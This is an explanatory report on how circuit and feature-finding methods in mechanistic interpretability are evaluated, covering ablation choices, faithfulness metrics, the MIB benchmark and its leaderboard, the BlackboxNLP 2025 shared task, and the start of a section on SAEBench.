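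*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of ablation can also change how circuits compare. It scored the IOI circuit alongside three that algorithms had found. ACDC removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes without them, EAP-IG ranks edges using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than ablating everything and 1 if it matches the full model.

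| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 |

Edge Pruning is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation. The table doesn't compare the algorithms fairly, because the EAP-IG circuit has 6,498 edges, the Edge Pruning circuits have fewer than 270, and Zhang and colleagues used resample ablation to choose the sizes of both. Still, which circuit is most faithful depends on the column. Circuit size alone does not explain such problems. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the worse of two equally large circuits can get the better faithfulness score, including on IOI.

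The sensitivity also appears in models other than GPT-2. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit. It reports that, under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B have zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.92. For this reason, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness number.

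### Averages and single sentences

Two researchers can run exactly the same ablation and still report different scores if they average differently. Let M(x) be the full model's logit difference on sentence x, and C(x) the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided:

ratio of averages = average of C(x) / average of M(x)

Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages:

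average of ratios = average of [C(x) / M(x)]

Two sentences are enough to show the difference.

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The ratio of averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%, so the circuit seems slightly too weak. The average of ratios is 137.5%, so the circuit seems much too strong. The ratio of averages gives more weight to sentences on which the model has a stronger preference, so sentence 1, with a preference of 4, counts eight times as much as sentence 2, with 0.5. The average of ratios counts both sentences equally.

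On the real IOI data, too, the average of ratios was substantially higher. Miller and colleagues call it the more natural metric, but when the model hardly prefers either name, M(x) is close to zero and the percentage can become enormous. Some IOI sentences scored over 10,000%, and a few of these can dominate the average. The ratio of averages avoids this problem on IOI because the average M(x) is far from zero, but it would fail on a task where strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled out.

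Neither formula shows whether the circuit works on individual sentences. If it recovered 0% on half of them and 200% on the other half, and the model's preference was equally strong throughout, both formulas would give 100%. In practice, for some versions of the test, the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and few sentences scored close to 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such worst cases and found that the IOI and docstring circuits behaved differently from the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

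GPT-2 gets fewer than 1% of IOI sentences wrong, so an average over all sentences reveals little about its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the 26-head circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Under resample ablation, it reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, although its faithfulness score was much lower. The mean-ablation score might be enough for a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 usually solves the task, but it is not enough for one trying to diagnose the model's failures.

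### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Testing ablations on a network whose true circuit is known might show which one is best. Miller and colleagues did this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. Because the network is compiled rather than trained, its exact algorithm is known in advance.

One of their two Tracr programs reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled network has an edge from the input to an attention head, and the head uses this edge only to learn the position of each letter. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

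1. Zero ablation deletes the position information. The head can no longer do its job and the output is wrong, so the edge belongs in the circuit.
2. Resample ablation replaces the signal with the one from another string. The third letter is in third position in every string, so the position information is the same as before. The output does not change, and the edge is unnecessary.

Both results are correct. The first circuit includes the part that works out where each letter is, and the second takes positions as given.

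The researchers who introduced ACDC overlooked this difference when they used Tracr networks to compare ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, and head importance scoring, which estimates importance from gradients. They defined the true circuit by zero ablation, but all three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. Two of the three also ablated nodes, even though the true circuit was a set of edges.

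Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resample ablation and adapted those two algorithms to ablate edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly on both programs. The earlier scores had understated the algorithms' performance because the reference circuit was defined differently from the one the algorithms were searching for.

This result creates a problem for the common practice of testing discovery algorithms by measuring how much of a published circuit they find. If an algorithm uses a different ablation from the one used to find the published circuit, a low score may reflect that mismatch. The result doesn't favour resample ablation, because an algorithm that searches with zero ablation should be scored against the zero-ablation circuit. It is also weak evidence of how the algorithms would do on a large language model, since the programs are tiny.

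### Recommended practices and their limits

Zhang and Nanda tried to reduce the variation by recommending particular methods. They tested activation patching on the same IOI circuit, corrupting the sentence either by adding random noise to the repeated name or by swapping it for the other name. Patching identified different heads depending on which corruption they used.

Zhang and Nanda argue that noise breaks the model's mechanism as well as removing information. In a normal sentence, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. When a name was swapped, they did the same for the new correct name, but with noise they split their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in a similar word wherever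 possible.

They also recommend logit difference over probability, because probability missed one of the two heads that work against the correct answer. After the name swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than that. Third, they suggest patching single layers before patching several neighbouring layers at once, and reading any joint result as an effect of the whole group. Joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

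However, they give no fixed rule for which tokens to corrupt. When they corrupted the second "John", their method missed most of the name mover heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They think each corruption traces different information through the model, and advise trying several.

Miller and colleagues extend this reasoning to ablation in general. They think some choices are wrong, since researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it with edge ablation, and those who specify word positions should test those positions. Otherwise, they often see no correct method, because "the ablation partly determines the task." In their view, zero ablation suits a circuit meant to include the mechanism for deciding that the next word is a name, while mean ablation suits one meant only to choose between the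 names.

Readers of Miller and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. The researchers replied that they had been trying to make the same point. A reader also noted that the term "mean ablation" is incomplete unless the dataset is specified, since a mean over ordinary web text would remove the expectation of a name just as zero ablation does. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

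The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Zhang and Nanda's evidence is a good reason to avoid random noise, but it doesn't settle whether to use mean or resample ablation, or whether to ablate nodes or edges. Their case for logit difference also depends on how the task is defined. They imagine a head that raises the scores of all names equally, and prefer logit difference because it ignores such a head, which they think doesn't belong in the IOI circuit. But someone studying how GPT-2 decides to output a name would want to include it.

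The faithfulness scores are hardest to reconcile under zero ablation. Zhang and Nanda worry about any intervention that gives the model signals unlike those it normally receives, and zeros can do that. If a circuit fails under zero ablation, the faithfulness score doesn't show whether the circuit lacks the mechanism for expecting a name or the zeros disrupted the parts it does have. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark later integrated faithfulness over many circuit sizes and fixed the ablation for everyone. That choice of ablation also fixed which version of the task the circuits have to perform.

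### Edges that the circuit does not include

Testing a set of edges by ablating nodes can make a circuit look much better than it is. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. An edge-level test keeps that edge and ablates the other nine, while a source-level test keeps all ten because the head is in the circuit.

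Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether language models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. They tested five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt contains a sequence of random words and later repeats its beginning, as in "A B C D ... A B C", and the model should continue with "D". They sorted the words into four frequency bands and added a control group drawn from all four. For each model and group, they ran ACDC three times on fresh samples, which produced 75 circuits.

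Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they shared divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model, and circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.39 to 0.79. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore came from rerunning the algorithm on a new sample.

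They then checked whether the remaining difference affected what the circuits did. They started with a core of edges found in all five bands, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the edges came from. For every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five bands closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits. Edges that seemed specialised for rare or common words mostly helped with copying in general.

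A source-level test would have made the core look more complete than it was. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was 12% with only its own edges and about 97% with every edge leaving its heads and MLP blocks. Across the five models, the source-level test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. These figures apply only to the core. In the four larger models, the complete circuits that ACDC found already retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the edge-level test, so a source-level test could inflate their scores much less.

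The IOI result fits this pattern even though the score moved the other way. The circuit's score was 13 points from perfect under node ablation and about 50 points from perfect under edge ablation. In both studies, the circuit looked closer to the full model when the test kept edges outside the circuit.

The choice of ablation mattered here as well. Under resample ablation, edges from one band helped that band more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. It was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it nearly vanished under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence, because the larger models were then close to chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference.

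A method that finds no specialisation may be unable to detect it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. ACDC found clearly different circuits for the two rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. ACDC can therefore detect a large difference, although this was an artificial case built to contain one.

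Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend using edge-level tests as the main measure, running the discovery algorithm at least three times, and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. In the largest model, 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data. Researchers cannot tell the stable edges from the replaceable ones with a single run. A second task, matching a verb to its subject, showed the same broad transfer between bands, but they did not repeat the source-level comparison there, so their estimate of the inflation comes from the copying task alone.

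## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: a common test for circuits and features

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a public test that scores methods for finding circuits and features on the same models, tasks and ablations. A group of 23 researchers released it in 2025, the year after Miller and colleagues showed how much the IOI circuit's score depended on such choices. MIB made direct comparisons possible and produced some clear results, including that SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons at isolating known concepts. It did not settle which circuit method is best, because its two circuit metrics often rank methods differently. The method that led its leaderboard in 2026 found circuits that score very high on one metric and must score badly on the other.

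### What the benchmark fixes

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses four tasks. Two of them, indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic, were already heavily studied in interpretability research. The other two are less familiar and were included because methods can improve on well-known tasks without improving in general.

| Task | Original input | Counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|
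| IOI | A sentence about Nick and John that ends "Nick offered a nail to" | The same sentence, ending "Bob offered a nail to" |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is" | "The sum of 42 and 29 is" |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | A question about an object's colour, which the prompt has just stated | The same question with the options reordered or relabelled |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | A school science question with four options | The same question with the options reordered or relabelled |

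The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Mueller and colleagues test each model only on tasks it can do. GPT-2 small, for instance, answers 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so they use it only for IOI.

MIB pairs every input with fixed counterfactual inputs. To ablate a component, it replaces the component's activation with its activation on one of these counterfactuals instead of on a randomly chosen sentence. Mueller and colleagues call this form of resample ablation "counterfactual ablation". They fix the pairs because, as Miller and colleagues had argued, the choice of replacement partly determines the task.

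The data are split into training, validation, public test and private test sets. Researchers develop a method on the first three and then upload their circuits or features, which the organisers' system scores on the private set. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that do not occur in the public ones. Circuits and features have separate leaderboards. Researchers may find circuits by any method, including one that uses a different ablation from the one used for scoring.

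### Why there are two circuit metrics

Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted the parts of a model that help it do a task. Others wanted every part that affects the task, including harmful ones such as the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the correct name's score. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate and gave each its own metric. Both metrics start from the faithfulness of a single circuit C:

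f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for C, then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A circuit that matches the full model has an f of 1. An f above 1 means the circuit has a larger logit difference in favor of the correct answer than the full model does.

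Most methods produce a score for every edge, and the researcher then keeps the edges above some cutoff. To stop the cutoff from deciding the comparison, MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Two invented methods show the difference:

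| | f at the smaller half of sizes | f at the larger half | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Method A's two errors cancel in CPR but add up in CMD. So for any set of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. For example, a CPR of 2 implies a CMD of at least 1.

The integrals give large circuits most of the weight. Seven of the ten measured sizes contain 10% of the edges or fewer, but those sizes cover only a tenth of the integration range, and sizes from 50% to 100% cover half. For example, circuits from a random ranking recover almost nothing until they contain half the edges, and then f climbs to 1 because the final circuit is the whole model. The area under that line is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measured exactly these values for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2.

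To compare circuits made of different units, they define size as a weighted edge count:

|C| = sum over edges (u, v) in C of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

N_u is the set of neurons in component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" here means any single number in an activation vector. If an MLP block outputs 1,000 numbers and feeds 40 later components, including the whole block adds 40 to the circuit's size, while including only 250 of its numbers adds 10.

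In the published tables, a method's CPR and CMD usually describe two different sets of circuits. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, but for CMD they use the edges with the largest absolute scores, since harmful edges count too.

### How the circuit methods compared

Large models have too many edges to patch one by one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output a_u between the two inputs by the slope of the logit difference with respect to v's input:

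estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the original and the counterfactual value. EAP-IG therefore averages the slope over several intermediate points, either between the two inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) or between the activations at each layer (EAP-IG-activations). Node attribution patching with the same averaging (NAP-IG) scores neurons instead of edges. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) instead learns which edges it can ablate while keeping the model's output the same.

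EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both metrics. Measuring each edge's effect exactly by patching was not reliably better than estimating it. On IOI, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

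Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) give an example of that second problem in *Slaying the Hydra*. When they patched groups of heads in the IOI circuit, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate when the name movers fail. When they also held samples of later components at their normal values to prevent this compensation, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

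The following scores come from the public test sets. The last column uses a network with a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | Llama, MCQA: CMD | Llama, MCQA: CPR | Known circuit: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.28 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 2.01 | 0.14 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 0.81 |
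| UGS | 0.03 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.74 |
| NAP-IG | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.96 | 0.62 |

On GPT-2, UGS has the same CMD as EAP-IG-inputs but less than half its CPR. UGS is trained to copy the model's behaviour, which should give an f near 1 and therefore a CPR near 1. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, NAP-IG has the highest CPR of any method Mueller and colleagues tested, but its CMD is more than twice that of either EAP-IG method. NAP-IG is therefore the method to choose there for finding components that promote correct answers, but not for reproducing the model's behaviour.

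Nobody knows the true circuit in a real network, so neither metric has a known best value there. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a fifth model whose circuit is known, following InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers trained to contain specified circuits. The added model has six layers with four heads each and implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They score each method on this model by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge in the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

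EAP-IG-activations ranked the true edges best. Exact patching, which was excellent on GPT-2, did worse than random scores. This single network is too small to overturn the other results, but it is the only part of the circuit track that can detect missing edges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out another gap in MIB, which tests whether a method finds the right components but not whether anyone can explain what they do. It builds a benchmark for such explanations from InterpBench's networks.

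### Interchange interventions

The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores one particular concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in a language model and in a simple program and compares the results:

1. Researchers write a program, called a causal model, that solves the task the way they think the language model does. For two-digit addition, it adds the ones digits, stores whether there is a 1 to carry, and uses that value when it adds the tens digits.
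2. They choose a base input, 17 + 25, and a counterfactual input, 30 + 47. The first needs a carry and the second does not.
3. They run the program on 17 + 25 but set the carry to the value it has for 30 + 47, which is 0. The answer becomes 32 instead of 42.
4. They run the language model on 30 + 47 and save the features that are supposed to hold the carry. Then they run it on 17 + 25 with the saved values in place of its own.
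5. If the language model also answers 32, this trial supports the claim about those features.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers match. MIB uses it for every task except IOI, where the program predicts a logit difference and the score is the squared error.

The choice of question pairs determines which concepts the test can tell apart. Suppose the right option is D, the fourth, in the base question and Z, the second of four options labelled E, Z, F and L, in the counterfactual question. After the swap, the model should answer B, the second label in the base question, if the swapped features encode the right option's position, and Z if they encode its label. If both questions used the same labels in the same order, the model should give the same answer in either case.

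### Distributed alignment search

A concept need not correspond to one number in an activation vector. It may lie along a direction that mixes many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from interchange interventions:

1. Choose a layer and a word position, and start with k random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Measure how far the base activation and the counterfactual activation extend along each direction.
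3. Give the base activation the counterfactual's values along these k directions, leave the rest of it unchanged, and let the language model finish its computation.
4. Compare the model's answer with the program's answer after the same swap, and adjust the directions to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat this over many training pairs, then measure accuracy on pairs that played no part in training.

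Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the counterfactual is (1, 5), and the concept lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). A vector's position along the diagonal depends on the sum of its two numbers, which is 4 for the base and 6 for the counterfactual. The swap must raise the base's sum to 6 without moving the vector in any other direction, so it gives (4, 2). The difference between the two numbers stays at 2. Swapping either number alone would have changed both the sum and the difference.

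DAS needs a causal model to learn from, so it can find only concepts that someone has already proposed. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they don't require such a hypothesis.

### SAE features against ordinary neurons

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other ways of dividing up an activation. The first three divide it into individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or features from two public SAE collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. In these three, a learned mask picks the units to swap for each concept. The fourth swaps the entire vector. The scores are percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

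| Units | Position of the right option (MCQA, Gemma) | Label of the right option (ARC Easy, Gemma) | Continent of a city (Gemma) | Carried 1 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 79 (96) | 88 (94) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Neurons | 56 (76) | 82 (99) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 78 (98) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| SAE features | 48 (57) | 70 (89) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
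| Whole vector | 43 (69) | 63 (100) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best overall, as expected of the only method that learns its directions from the causal model. More surprisingly, SAE features rarely beat plain neurons when averaged over layers, and where they did, as for a city's continent in Gemma, they led by a single point. Mueller and colleagues add on the project's website that SAEs were inconsistent, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst.

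This is good evidence against using these SAEs to locate a concept that a researcher can already name, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has named. The setup may also have disadvantaged the SAEs. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and in these tests the part it missed kept its original value during the swap. If that part contained some of the information about a concept, no choice of SAE features could have transferred that information.

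The ranking here also depends on whether scores are averaged over layers. For the label of the right option, swapping the whole vector works 100% of the time at the best layer and beats DAS, but averaged over layers it scores 63% against 88% for DAS. Swapping the whole vector can transfer the answer at a layer where little else matters, but it cannot separate the label from the position.

No method found the carried 1 convincingly, and in Gemma every score was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions cannot capture. All these tests exclude inputs the model gets wrong, so they can't show how its errors arise.

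### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, held an open competition on MIB in 2025. Four teams submitted ten methods, eight for circuits and two for features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on the private test sets.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, combines existing methods. Its parallel version averages the scores that EAP and the two kinds of EAP-IG give each edge. The sequential version starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores, and a hybrid averages the scores from all four methods. A team led by Nikankin kept EAP-IG's scores but selected edges differently. It recomputed the scores on resampled data, dropped edges whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges.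 A third team scored whole paths from input to output.

| Method, on IOI | GPT-2: CMD | GPT-2: CPR | Qwen: CMD | Qwen: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 1.71 |
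| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Selection of stable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The first two rows use the same method and differ only in the ablation used to find the circuit. On GPT-2, switching from mean to counterfactual ablation lowers the CMD from 0.29 to 0.03, a bigger improvement than any team achieved over the baselines. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual ablation has an advantage here because MIB also uses it for scoring. Miller and colleagues had found the same effect in compiled networks. On Qwen, however, mean ablation does much better on CPR, scoring 0.71 against 0.26 for counterfactual ablation.

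Selecting stable edges gave the strongest CMD scores overall, and the hybrid ensemble gave the strongest CPR scores. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one appears to depend on the metric. On GPT-2, CMD hardly separates the entries any more, since they all score 0.02 or 0.03. Several teams submitted nothing for the larger models, so the table is incomplete there.

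CPR separates the entries more, but it was not very stable. On the private IOI sentences, Mueller and colleagues reported a CPR of 1.99 for EAP-IG-inputs with Qwen, while Arad and colleagues reported 1.63. The shared task used 1,000 of these sentences and the original paper used 10,000, which may explain part of the change. This drop of 0.36 is larger than the best ensembles' lead of 0.25 over EAP-IG-inputs in the same column, so that lead could be due to the choice of sample.

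In the features track, one team extended DAS by passing the activations through a nonlinear function during training. In Llama, the simpler of its two versions raised average accuracy from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent. For the carried 1, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The second version, which contained a small neural network, did about as well as the simpler one. Arad and colleagues urge caution about both gains because other research has shown that a flexible enough function can seem to find almost any concept, even one the model does not have. High accuracy might therefore reflect what the added function learned.

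### The leaderboard in 2026

In September 2026, a new method led the circuit leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for each component. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components, replaces the rest with counterfactual signals, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. One training run therefore produces a ranking for circuits of every size.

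This training target is very close to what CPR measures. An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits promote the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. Since CMD cannot be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, these circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, while random circuits score about 0.7. This is acceptable if the aim is to find components that promote the correct answer, which is the aim Mueller and colleagues gave for CPR, because leaving out components that work against that answer should push CPR above 1. But the circuits' first place is not evidence that they reproduce the model's computation most accurately.

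Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because f has no upper limit, so very large values at a few circuit sizes can hide failures at others, and because the metric gives small circuits very little weight. They propose a measure called compactness, which is how often the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the components therefore counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

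Vaidyanathan and colleagues make related objections, comparing two rankings for a grammar task in Qwen3. The first gives circuits that work at small sizes, while the second gives circuits that work only at larger sizes and then overshoot. Both CPR and CMD favour the second. The researchers add two measures based on removing a circuit instead of keeping it. "Kill" is the share of the task's logit difference that disappears when they patch the circuit. "Net" subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. If patching an IOI circuit removes 90% of the logit difference on IOI, 20% on addition and 40% on a grammar task, the net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of their own method beat Arora and colleagues' published circuits on CMD, kill and net.

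Anyone can check these criticisms of CPR because they follow from its formula. Still, both papers introduced new metrics together with new methods that did well on them. Researchers also choose among MIB's existing metrics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD, and only for Llama, where its method came first on three tasks and second on two. It could take the competing scores from the MIB paper without rerunning anything, which is a benefit of a fixed protocol. A reader comparing that method with Arora and colleagues' would still have to weigh a CMD score against a CPR score.

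### When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

CPR and CMD both depend on f, so any fault in measuring faithfulness by ablation also affects them. One such fault is rating the worse of two equally large circuits above the better one, and Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens.

They called one circuit better than another if it had a higher Q, the share of its answers on unseen prompts that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, any later year counted as right. They measured faithfulness, F, on separate prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F.

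They first made circuits without a discovery algorithm, by swapping some components of known circuits for others. They used four tasks with published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten tasks from InterpBench. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits when measured with resample ablation and 53.4%, worse than chance, when measured with zero ablation. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better F had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average. On IOI, the rate was 6.1% with resample ablation, 24.7% with mean ablation and 19.5% with zero ablation. The circuits and their Q values were the same for every ablation method.

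They then compared circuits that four discovery methods had found in the four tasks with published circuits. Under resample ablation, the misranking rates were:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

The losses are small, and some of these reversals may be sampling noise. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts, so a loss of one percentage point corresponds to about one prompt. But noise cannot explain the zero-ablation result on Greater-Than. The score is not a valid guide to Q in that case, and using more prompts would not fix this.

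Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which ablation changes the inputs of the components inside the circuit. A head in the circuit normally reads signals from across the model. The test replaces many of those signals, and one circuit may perform better than another under the replacements for reasons unrelated to normal use. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point, in which the wrong order also held on new prompts. They then restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration made the score favour the better circuit. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

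Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so a few successes could have come from luck, although a set counted only if it also worked on prompts not used in the search. The 100 pairs were not a random sample, so the result does not mean that context distortion causes 96% of all misrankings. They also note that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not have computed.

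Like F, the score it is used to judge, Q relies on resample ablation, so it measures behaviour in an altered context. A circuit can also give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. A misranking therefore shows that the two ablation-based measures disagree, and that choosing circuits by F reduces agreement with the model's answers. It cannot show which circuit is closer to the true mechanism.

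Geng and colleagues did not test CPR or CMD. The closest measure they tested was F computed from logit differences under resample ablation. It misranked 16.4% of the discovered pairs in the four tasks with published circuits. MIB uses fixed counterfactual partners instead of randomly drawn prompts, and it combines ten circuit sizes into one number. Errors at different sizes might partly cancel, or they might all favour the same method.

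## SAEBench: how reliable a shared set of metrics is

Like circuits, SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which features a real language model uses. SAEBench is a public set of tests that scores any SAE on several proxy metrics, and it has become the standard way to compare new designs. In 2026 one of its co-authors audited the metrics, advised researchers to stop using two of them, and found that most of the others can't distinguish between similar SAEs.

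### Training an SAE

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of features h, and its decoder turns h back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In the basic design,

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where the W's and b's are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_D, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's value. Training adjusts the learned numbers to minimise

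loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. L0 is the average number of features active at once.

Later designs changed how an SAE keeps this number low. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features. BatchTopK lets the number vary from one activation to the next and fixes only the average. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of its feature list, such as the first 2,048 of 32,768 features, which encourages it to put general concepts there.

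Low reconstruction error and few active features do not guarantee that an SAE's features are meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited features that assigns a separate one to every activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would explain nothing.

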